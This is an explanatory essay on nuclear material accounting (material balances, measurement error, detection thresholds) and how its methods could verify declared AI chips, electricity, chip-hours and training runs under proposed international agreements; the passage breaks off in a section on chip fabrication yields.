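# Reconciling declared chips, power, chip-hours and training runs: an AI counterpart to nuclear material accounting

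## How nuclear material accounting works

Several researchers have proposed that states or companies declare how many artificial intelligence (AI) chips they hold, how much electricity those chips use, how many hours the chips run and which AI models are trained on them. An inspector would check whether these declarations agree with one another and ask about missing chips or computing that no declared project accounts for. No agreement in force requires such declarations. The method comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have compared declared stocks and flows of uranium and plutonium for about half a century.

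Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the model agreement, quoted in Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), safeguards aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The procedure resembles a financial audit. Plant operators keep the books, the state sends the IAEA reports based on them, and IAEA inspectors independently check some of the figures. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes this bookkeeping as the fundamental safeguard, complemented by seals and cameras.

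### One batch through the books

Nuclear material is accounted for within material balance areas. Each area is a plant, or part of a plant, where the operator can measure every transfer in and out and establish how much material is inside. Most plants form a single area, though large ones may need several. The operator reports what crosses the area's boundary and what is inside on the day of stocktaking, but not movements within the area. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

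Within each area, the IAEA and the state agree on key measurement points, which are places where the material is in a form that can be measured. These could be a receiving bay with a scale or a storage vault.

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, ships five cans of plutonium oxide powder to a fuel factory. The five cans make up one batch, a portion of material described by a single set of measurements. The plant weighs the powder, analyses a sample and records that the powder contains 10.00 kg of plutonium. It enters a decrease of 10.00 kg in its inventory change report, the form that lists material added to or removed from an area. The factory enters a matching increase in its own report, and the IAEA pairs the two entries. The factory then makes its own measurements and finds 9.95 kg of plutonium. It records the 0.05 kg gap, called a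 shipper/receiver difference, as a separate adjustment.

Workers now blend the powder with uranium oxide and press it into pellets, so the original batch no longer exists. Its plutonium is then listed under other names, in fuel rods, drums of scrap and waste. Some of it sticks to the inside of the equipment. When finished fuel leaves the factory, another inventory change report records the shipment.

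About once a year the operator cleans out the process equipment, measures all the nuclear material on hand, and records it in a physical inventory listing, with one entry per batch. A material balance report then combines the changes since the last stocktaking with the stock the operator measured.

### Material unaccounted for

The balance itself is one line of arithmetic. The IAEA, in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, writes it as

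MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where MUF is material unaccounted for, PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there.

Suppose the fuel factory began the year with 40 kg of plutonium, received 60 kg after adjustment for shipper/receiver differences, and shipped 70 kg, giving a book inventory of 30 kg. The stocktaking finds 29.5 kg, so MUF = (40 + 60 − 70) − 29.5 = 0.5 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. The 29.5 kg becomes the opening stock for the next period, so later balances leave out the 0.5 kg discrepancy unless someone adds successive MUFs together.

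Whether half a kilogram matters depends first on the kind of plant. In an item facility, the material stays in units that can be identified individually, such as fuel assemblies with serial numbers. The operator counts them, so MUF should be exactly zero, and any other value points to an accounting mistake or a missing item. A bulk facility handles powders, liquids, gases, or pellets too numerous to identify individually, so its operator has to weigh, sample and analyse the material. Shoman (2024) notes in *MAPIT User's Guide*, a manual for software that analyses nuclear accounts, that no measurement except counting is completely accurate. In practice, a bulk facility therefore never has a MUF of exactly zero, even when nothing is missing.

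Measurement error is only one source of MUF. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) also lists powder that lodges in cracks and pores of the equipment, scrap and waste in forms that are hard to measure, bad estimates, incompetence, diversion by the state and theft by insiders. Trapped powder can build up from year to year, and the operator may have to dismantle the equipment to recover it. Nobody can rule out that the material has left the facility until the cause of the MUF is found.

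### Sigma

To judge a MUF, an inspector needs to know how large a discrepancy measurement error alone would produce. Sigma, the standard deviation of the balance due to measurement error, measures this.

Shoman describes each reading as the true value multiplied by (1 + r + s). The random error r changes with every measurement, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. The systematic error s, which might come from a badly calibrated scale, shifts every reading the same way until somebody recalibrates the instrument, so repeating the measurement doesn't remove it.

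Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives sigma from these errors. For each term of the balance, the analyst multiplies the square of the quantity by the sum of the squared random and systematic relative errors. The analyst then adds the results and subtracts a correction, because the same instrument measures the opening and closing stock, so part of its constant bias cancels. In the fuel factory example, each of the four quantities has a random error of 0.5% and a systematic error of 0.5%. The receipts contribute 0.180 kg², the shipments 0.245, the opening stock 0.080 and the closing stock 0.044. Subtracting the correction of 0.059 leaves 0.490, whose square root gives a sigma of 0.70 kg. The factory's MUF of 0.5 kg is about 0.7 sigma, which is ordinary for a plant that has not diverted any material.

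The IAEA also publishes the overall error it expects in a closed balance at each kind of bulk facility. It set these figures in the 1970s from operating experience. They are 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% for a plutonium fuel factory, 1% for a plant that reprocesses plutonium and 25% for a separate waste store. Because these errors are relative, sigma in kilograms grows with the amount of material that passes through the plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

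### How much, how soon and how surely

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass. The IAEA's timeliness goals specify how quickly inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion of that amount, based roughly on the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

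| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

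Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235. The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's current glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition, as quoted by Cochran. The agency can accept longer times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. A yearly balance cannot meet a one-month goal, so inspectors also verify inventories between stocktakings.

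Both sets of numbers have critics. Cochran's organisation, NRDC, had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, which would put plutonium near 1 kg. Cochran was also puzzled that the detection goal for plutonium metal is a month when the agency estimates the conversion time at 7–10 days. He thought even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state that had already taken the material.

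The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, proposed the first numerical goals in 1977. It offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The goals included a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false alarm probability below 5%. The detection probability is the chance that an alarm follows a diversion of a given size. The false alarm probability is the chance of an alarm when nobody has taken anything.

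Together these two percentages fix the size of loss that a balance can reliably reveal. If nobody has taken any material, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation sigma. Only 5% of that curve lies above 1.645 sigma, so an inspector who accepts 5% false alarms sets the alarm there. If a state removes an amount L, the curve shifts up by L. A loss of 1.645 sigma would centre the curve on the alarm level, so the alarm would go off only half the time. For 95% detection, 95% of the shifted curve has to lie above the alarm level. Its centre must then be another 1.645 sigma higher, which requires a loss of 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 sigma.

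For the fuel factory, that is 2.3 kg. A loss of one sigma, 0.7 kg, would set off the alarm about 26% of the time.

An inspector can lower the alarm threshold to catch smaller losses, but this causes more false alarms at honest plants. At a 5% false-alarm rate, closing 100 honest balances in a year would already produce five false alarms on average. Kuperman and colleagues note that each one can interrupt production, and that past operators have reacted to frequent alarms by ignoring them or even switching off the detection system. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, thought the agency was too cautious about false alarms. He argued that people put up with them at airport security, and that the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium would be far worse than a delayed passenger. His comparison leaves out that under a treaty, an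 alarm amounts to a suspicion against a government.

### A plant too large for its own accounts

The best-known application of the 3.29 rule is Marvin Miller's calculation for Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in Japan with a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the calculation in 1990, and Lyman reviewed it fifteen years later.

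Miller's result implies a throughput of roughly 7,480 kg of plutonium a year, slightly less than 1% of the fuel, which is consistent with the plutonium content of about 1% in spent fuel from ordinary power reactors. With the IAEA's expected error of 1% and one balance a year, sigma is about 75 kg, and 3.29 sigma is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

A MUF of about 123 kg triggers the alarm in this calculation, and a true loss of 246 kg would trigger it 95% of the time. Lyman describes the 246 kg a little loosely, as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. Smaller losses can also trigger it, but removing 8 kg, enough for a single bomb and about a tenth of sigma, raises the probability of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. To detect 8 kg at the recommended rates, the operator of such a plant would need a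 sigma of 2.4 kg, which means measurements about thirty times more accurate than the expected 1%.

Kuperman and colleagues repeated the 246 kg figure in 2014. Lyman co-wrote that paper, so it does not independently confirm the earlier one, but the arithmetic is easy to check and only the 1% is open to dispute. Cochran put the usual inventory difference at reprocessing plants between 0.5 and 1% of throughput. Even the lower figure would give about 123 kg, or 15 significant quantities. The 1% is an expected value, and a well-run plant may do better. But it appears in both Miller's 1990 paper and the 2022 glossary, and Lyman took the fact that it was still in use when he wrote as a sign that measurement had hardly improved.

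For a time the IAEA used an "accountancy verification goal", set at the size of loss that existing measurements could be expected to reveal. Lyman reports that the term had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. He writes that some people saw the change as a move to a stricter standard, but that it might equally have served to hide how little the accounts could detect.

Miller's remedy was to close the balance more often. In one week the plant would process about 144 kg of plutonium, and a 1% error on that amount gives a threshold of 4.7 kg, which is below 8 kg. This calculation ignores errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the pipes and tanks. Weekly balances also help only against an abrupt removal, since a patient state could spread its diversion over many weeks. A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that took one every week would do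 nothing else. Operators therefore have to rely on instruments that estimate the material in process while the plant runs. This is called near-real-time accountancy, and its value depends on the accuracy of those instruments. Lyman had seen no report claiming that the Rokkasho safeguards system, a large multinational effort, could meet the detection goals.

### The inspector's own measurements

The MUF calculation uses the operator's figures, so if the operator and the state work together, they can remove plutonium and alter the entries to match, and MUF will look normal. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a diversion in a bulk plant. In diversion into MUF, the records are accurate and the state relies on measurement error to hide the missing material. In diversion into D, the operator falsifies entries, for example by overstating how much material left as waste or understating how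 much came in.

D is the difference between the operator's values and the inspector's. The inspector measures a random sample of containers and compares each result with the declared value for that container. The IAEA (1982) explains in a statistical manual for safeguards that comparing container by container cancels out the natural variation in their contents. If an operator had no measured values, the inspector would have to estimate the whole stock from the sample alone, and chance differences between the sampled containers and the rest could become a major source of error.

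Imagine that the fuel factory's closing stock of 29.5 kg sits in 100 cans and that the operator skims 2 kg evenly from all of them without changing the listing. MUF is still 0.5 kg. The inspector measures 25 cans and finds on average 0.02 kg less plutonium than the operator declared. Scaled up to 100 cans, the shortfall is 2 kg. Closing stock has a minus sign in the MUF equation, so D is −2 kg, and the inspector computes

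MUF − D = 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5 kg.

MUF − D estimates what MUF would have been if the inspector had measured everything. It includes both the loss that shows in the operator's books and the loss that false entries conceal, so a test on it covers both. It has its own sigma, which also includes the inspector's measurement errors.

The operator could instead empty seven cans completely, which also yields about 2 kg. An inspector can identify an empty can by opening it or using a simple instrument, but must first select at least one of the seven. A random draw of 25 cans out of 100 misses all of them about 12% of the time. If the operator skims a little from every can, detection no longer depends on which cans are drawn, but each can in the sample has only a small shortfall, which an accurate instrument may reveal. An inspection plan therefore combines many quick checks for gross defects with fewer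 precise measurements.

All of this assumes that the inspector's measurements are independent. Lyman notes that the IAEA has to share an on-site laboratory with the operator at Rokkasho, which saves money but creates an opportunity for tampering.

### Seals, cameras and undeclared plants

A material balance can be wrong if its list of inputs and outputs is incomplete. Plutonium that leaves through an unmonitored pipe bypasses the key measurement points, and an operator can hide a shortage on inspection day by borrowing cans from another site. Inspectors guard against both with containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras. An intact seal indicates that nobody has opened a container since its last measurement, so the inspector does not need to measure it again. A camera over a spent fuel pool can record transfers that the operator did not declare. The IAEA draws the boundaries of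 material balance areas partly so that seals and cameras can help ensure that no flow goes unmeasured.

Seals and cameras cannot make up for imprecise accounting in a bulk plant. Some reprocessing plants have seals on their tanks of plutonium solution and cameras on the route from the fuel pool to the cutting machine, but Kuperman and colleagues write that the maze of pipes, valves and pumps in between leaves many places that neither device can cover. They consider the devices a useful complement to better accounting, but not a replacement for it.

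Nuclear material accounts cover only declared plants. Safeguards specialists distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. A declaration is correct if the material it lists exists in the stated amounts and places, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The material balance tests only correctness, so a state could pass with perfect figures at every declared site while running another plant it had never declared.

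Some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had undeclared material at undeclared locations. The discovery of this material led the IAEA to begin a reform, Programme 93+2, in 1993. The reform produced the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. The agency can then consider such a state as a whole and, if it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first drew that conclusion in 1999.

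Searching for hidden plants is different work from closing a balance, and its results are less certain. Cochran cites an estimate by Miller that a centrifuge plant able to produce 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year might occupy about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every such site. Even so, once the agency has drawn its favourable conclusion about a state, it may relax some of the accounting at declared plants, reasoning that a diverter would need a hidden facility to use the material. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires high confidence in finding hidden facilities and assumes that the material could not go to a second country.

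Lyman adds that strict accounting of declared material matters even where hidden plants are the main worry, because a secret enrichment plant needs uranium and a secret reprocessing plant needs spent fuel. If the state cannot take either from a declared site without detection, it must also find an undeclared source.

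## Which AI quantities can be balanced, and who has proposed it

Training a large AI model takes computer chips, data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and often water. An inspector could try to keep accounts of any of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, compares the six by how specialised they are, meaning how far their use is limited to large-scale AI, and by how large a physical footprint they have.

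| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Of the inputs to AI, only chips are both fairly specialised and hard to hide, so an inspector can track them without prying into much else. Data and algorithms fit on a disk, which a state could easily hide. Staff spend only part of their time on AI, and newcomers can learn the work. Electricity use leaves visible traces, such as the dedicated substations that serve many large data centres, but factories and cities use electricity too. Some data centres evaporate 1,800 to 2,900 litres of water per megawatt-hour, while others cool with chillers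 and need none.

Choosing chips as the quantity to balance also limits what the accounts can cover. Baker and colleagues aim only at projects that need thousands of high-end chips for several months, because smaller ones could go undetected within the margin of error.

### Four declarations

From here on, the example site is a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, close to the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The operator closes its accounts every 90 days. Over that period the chips provide 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million available chip-hours.

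A balance for the site would draw on four declarations.

| Declaration | Who would declare it | Unit | What an inspector could check independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | The owner or operator, or the state on their behalf | Chips of each type, with serial numbers | Count the chips, read the serial numbers and compare them with production and sales records |
| Electricity used | The data-centre operator | Megawatt-hours | Install separate meters |
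| Chip-hours used | The operator or cloud provider | Active chip-hours | Use meters and other sensors that show when chips are running |
| Training runs performed | The AI developer | FLOP, and the chip-hours each run took | Calculate the operations from the model, code and data, or rerun parts of the work |

Chips differ in speed, so a bare count can mislead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents. Under this draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each state would register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and how they are connected, and the state would update it at least every 90 days.

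Electricity fits this list imperfectly, because the proposals mostly have the inspector measure it rather than the operator declare it. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole data centre, but their readings include power used by cooling and other equipment, which the inspector has to subtract. Metering each chip would avoid that problem, but according to Baker and colleagues it might require redesigning servers to put a sensor between every chip and its power supply. They suggest metering the units that distribute power to each server as one way to count chip-hours. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

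Chip-hours can be counted as available or active. A chip that sits idle for an hour adds one available chip-hour and no active ones. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so the unit is familiar and operators have commercial reasons to record it.

Operators have to declare their other workloads as well as their training runs. Data centres also use chip-hours for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests, and some run scientific simulations on the same chips. An honest operator who declared only training would show a large gap between the chip-hours it used and the chip-hours it declared.

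The declarations connect as follows. The number of chips and the length of the period set a ceiling on available chip-hours. Electricity and other measurements indicate how many of those hours were active, and the declared work should explain nearly all the active ones:

Unaccounted chip-hours = measured active chip-hours − chip-hours explained by verified declared work

If inspectors measured 190 million active chip-hours at the example site and could verify the work done in 185 million of them, 5 million would remain unaccounted for. This figure corresponds to MUF in nuclear accounting, although chip-hours behave differently from plutonium.

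### How far the comparison with plutonium holds

Nuclear material accounting applies to chip counts almost unchanged. Chips stay in service for a few years, have serial numbers, and cannot be blended or dissolved as plutonium powder can. In accounting terms, a data centre is an item facility, so its chip balance should be exactly zero.

But a forbidden training run doesn't remove any chips. Diverting plutonium means taking it out of the plant, which leaves a shortfall in the books unless someone falsifies them. A state can misuse chips without moving them from their racks, so an inspector would still count every one. Even a perfect chip count therefore shows only how many chips a state owns. Baker and colleagues point out that this would be enough for a treaty that only capped each party's total computing power, as long as inspectors could also rule out hidden clusters. Most rules about how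 chips are used require some accounting of chip-hours.

Chip-hours cannot be stored, so the opening and closing stocks are both zero. The example site has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day, and any it doesn't use are lost. The nuclear equation, which has two inventories and two flows, therefore reduces to a comparison of the hours available with the hours used. This helps the inspector, because a verified chip count sets a firm upper limit on total chip-hours.

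The disadvantage is that past chip-hours cannot be measured again. When a fuel factory finds less material than its books show, workers can clean out the equipment and repeat the stocktaking. An inspector who had no sensors in place when the chips were running must rely on logs, which the operator may have written. Rerunning a declared job can confirm that it produces the declared result, but it does not reveal undeclared chip-hours.

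Plutonium also keeps its mass on the way from powder to pellet, apart from slow radioactive decay, but no such law fixes how many operations a chip performs in an hour. At full speed the example site would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, though real work reaches only part of that. Baker and colleagues put a chip's utilisation at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software quality. For training, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into operations the model needs, is commonly around 50%.

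Suppose the developer at the example site declares a single run of 1.94 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At an MFU of 25%, the run would have taken all 216 million chip-hours. At 50%, it would have taken 108 million, leaving enough for a second run of the same size. Both cases are consistent with the declared figure, so the inspector needs another way to estimate MFU.

The operation is also an ambiguous unit. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and developers often have chips repeat a calculation because fetching the stored result would take longer. Scher and colleagues propose handling number formats by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This prevents a developer from choosing the lower count, but it does not make operations easier to infer from chip-hours.

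The comparison is weakest after a violation. A state with stolen plutonium still has to make weapon parts from it, which leaves others some time to intervene, whereas a trained model is ready when the run ends. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that people can then copy the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without detection and run them on consumer graphics cards. Seizing the data centre would not recover the copies.

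Inspectors would therefore have to act before or during the run, and quarterly accounts are too slow for that. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit the example site would reach in less than six hours at an MFU of 50%. Their draft requires states to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and to wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to stop a run midway should look for runs at a fraction of the forbidden size and check chips on a rolling basis. A closed balance would still help to deter violations and establish what happened, but it could not alert inspectors in time to stop a run.

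Finally, better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same from decade to decade. The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would therefore need regular revision. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

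### The dispute over the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison altogether. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that governments should focus on practical rules for particular sectors.

Supporters of the comparison can answer that uranium has civilian uses too, and Shavit notes that centrifuges can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. But an inspector can sample the uranium and measure its enrichment. Shavit concedes that harmless and harmful training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. An inspector who knows that a site used 100 million chip-hours for training can estimate how large the run could have been, but not what the model is for. Chip accounts therefore suit rules about the scale of training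 much better than rules about its purpose, unless the inspector can also examine the model, code and data.

Krawec (2026) takes a narrower approach in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewing 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and considering whether something similar to each could work for AI. Several of these tools, such as the collection of public information, don't depend on measuring radioactive material. In Krawec's view, critics usually reject an "IAEA for AI" at the level of the whole organisation, citing differences in the technology, enforceability or the role of states. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs such an agency.

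This is a good reply for tools that can stand alone, such as a public database of AI developments, which a research group could start next year without anyone's permission. It is less convincing for material accounting, because an inventory is useful to an inspector only if somebody can demand it, check it and compare it with other inventories. Material accounting therefore requires much of the institution too. Krawec's ratings reflect this, with the inventory report scoring lowest of the three tools the paper discusses in detail.

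The objection about the role of states is easier to answer. Private companies own most large AI data centres, but nuclear inspectors also deal with private companies, whose governments take on the treaty obligations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists likely similarities between the two fields, including the need to control corporate as well as government activity, protect secrets and verify nationwide inventories of dual-use items. Baker saw a bigger difference in political will, because states treated AI security as a fairly low priority in 2023 and would probably not accept inspections as costly as those for nuclear material.

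### From chip logs to balanced accounts

Baker and Shavit, who published in the same year and cite each other, set out much of what later authors built on. Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Developers would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer which run had produced each fingerprint. Supply-chain tracking would show how many chips the developer owned, so that nobody could keep a batch out of the sample.

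This connects two of the four declarations, chips held and training runs performed, one chip at a time, but it does not add up chip-hours or electricity. It also leaves gaps from the start, because hundreds of thousands of chips had already gone on sale, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to tell a training run from other work on the same chip, such as a climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the declaring party agreed to have monitored.

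Baker drew on nuclear history in research done mainly as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. Baker concludes that inspectors could feasibly adapt nuclear material accounting to AI chips, with at least three layers of defence against cheating. On Baker's rough calculations, inspections would cost less than, or very roughly the same as, those that states accept for nuclear non-proliferation, provided the rules covered only heavy AI development in data centres. Baker's accounts track where the chips are and whether anyone has tampered with them. Baker relies on built-in mechanisms like those Shavit describes to track what the chips do.

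Baker also uses the history of IAEA safeguards to suggest that partial accounts would be a reasonable start if the rules left room to expand them. The first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. They expanded to all of a state's declared facilities during the 1960s, and in many states to undeclared ones only in the 1990s, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. Starting with partial accounts also carries a risk, since Iraq came close to a weapon while safeguards were still partial.

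Two years later Baker led the RAND paper, which turned the idea into an explicit balance. Baker and colleagues reworked the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations into four subgoals. An inspector must establish that declared work took place as described (1.A) and complied with the rules (1.B), that nobody used declared clusters for undeclared work (2.A), and that no undeclared clusters exist (2.B). The papers call the declaring party the Prover and the inspector the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security.

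Baker and colleagues' Subgoal 2.A is the balance, a comparison between the computation that known sites carried out and the computation that declared work explains. They call this "compute accounting", a term earlier writers had used for estimating how much computation a customer consumed on a particular cluster. They outline three ways to make the comparison, all of which still need research because no simple measurement shows how fast a chip is computing.

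Baker and colleagues also explain why a good balance isn't enough. A state that wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Small violations can add up, for example when a state combines some unaccounted time at declared sites with a small secret cluster. To allow for this, they suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the size of the violation the treaty aims to detect.

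MIRI's draft treaty contains most of what a balance would need. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, which they believe could kill everyone, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Article V of their draft sets up the chip register, requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, and treats broken chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Article VI provides for tracking new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Article VII commits states to accepting continuous on-site verification of total chip use. The permitted methods include power measurements, declarations of what the chips are running and reruns of that work.

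All four quantities appear in these articles, but the draft never requires them to agree. Article VII specifies no equation or error tolerance and leaves the choice of methods to the technical body. If inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance about how a site uses its chips, the operator must switch them off. This would simplify the accounts, but the operator would lose the use of its chips whenever a measurement problem went unresolved. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, where other states may have the strongest reasons to want a reliable balance.

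Krawec's AI version of the nuclear physical inventory listing, a "Hardware Inventory Report", would list the chips in a data centre along with its processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Companies would submit it confidentially to a central authority. Krawec describes how the nuclear listing feeds into a material balance, but proposes no equivalent calculation when discussing the hardware report. Krawec includes summaries of computing use separately, among the things that developers might report voluntarily.

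Krawec rates the inventory report's feasibility as "Low", considering it conceptually sound but unlikely soon because no central body has the power to demand it. This differs from Baker's assessment because Krawec was looking largely at the near future, whereas Baker asked whether the method could work after substantial preparation. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating and the public database a high one. Tools that need more legal authority are rated lower, and accounting needs a great deal of it.

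### What the law already requires

Some governments have demanded parts of these declarations. Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document the computing resources used for training (for instance, in FLOP), the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Most open-source models are exempt unless they are classed as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold.

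An inspector could use these files to begin checking a training-run declaration, but they contain far too little information for a balance. Each file describes a model rather than a site, so it doesn't show how many chips the developer had or what else those chips did. Developers keep the documentation themselves and hand it over when the authorities ask. If a developer doesn't know how much energy a model consumed, Annex XI allows an estimate based on the computing resources used. That estimate will agree with the declared computing even if the declaration is false.

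Separate EU rules require most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. These reports cover whole sites, as an electricity declaration should, but neither set of rules requires anyone to compare a site's electricity use with the models trained there.

The United States briefly went further on chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the capacity of the example site. It also covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government had demanded these declarations without an international agency, but it could do so only for companies within reach of US law.

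## Balancing chip production, transfers and inventories

The EU and US rules dealt with individual models, sites and companies. To learn how many AI chips a whole state has, an inspector needs a national account:

Expected closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified retirements

The number of chips on the books should equal the number that inspectors can find at the end of the period. Suppose a state declares 1.2 million AI chips on 1 January. Over the year its factories finish 200,000 chips, its companies import 150,000 and export 20,000, and owners destroy 30,000 in front of inspectors. The books should then show 1.5 million chips. If owners can show inspectors only 1,498,000, 2,000 chips are missing.

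| Term | Record behind it | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Owners' registrations, with serial numbers | Compare them with several years of manufacturers' sales records |
| Production | Factory and test logs | Monitor the machines, the materials bought and the factory gates |
| Imports and exports | Customs entries, invoices and delivery receipts | Match each entry with the other country's |
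| Verified retirements | Certificates of destruction | Watch the destruction, in person or by camera |
| Closing count | Each site's list of chips | Check randomly chosen serial numbers |

Someone needs to witness a chip's retirement, because a chip recorded as scrapped could still be running at a hidden site. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, governments could buy broken chips at a low price to give owners a reason to hand them over. Baker suggests that owners could instead store old chips under supervision until they are obsolete.

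The account also needs a separate line for each chip model, because otherwise a surplus of one could hide a shortage of another. Converting everything into H100-equivalents would make this problem worse. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese buyers probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, and it is slow at arithmetic, so those chips count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

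### From wafer to server

A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer. Workers cut the wafer into pieces, called dies, and discard those that fail testing. A packaging plant then joins the usable dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an assembler puts the finished chips into servers.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, according to If Anyone Builds It, a website that publishes a draft treaty with notes. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced fabs need. The notes recommend monitoring sales of these lithography machines, memory production, die fabrication and every later production step.

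Until packaging, accounting for chips is like accounting for material at a bulk facility, because the number of usable dies depends on the yield, the share of dies that pass testing. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large dies each, or 600,000 dies in total. A yield of 65% gives 390,000 usable dies, and a yield of 70% gives 420,000. A fab that achieved 70% but declared 65% would leave 30,000 usable dies undeclared, and an inspector who knew the yield only to within five percentage points couldn't detect the discrepancy.

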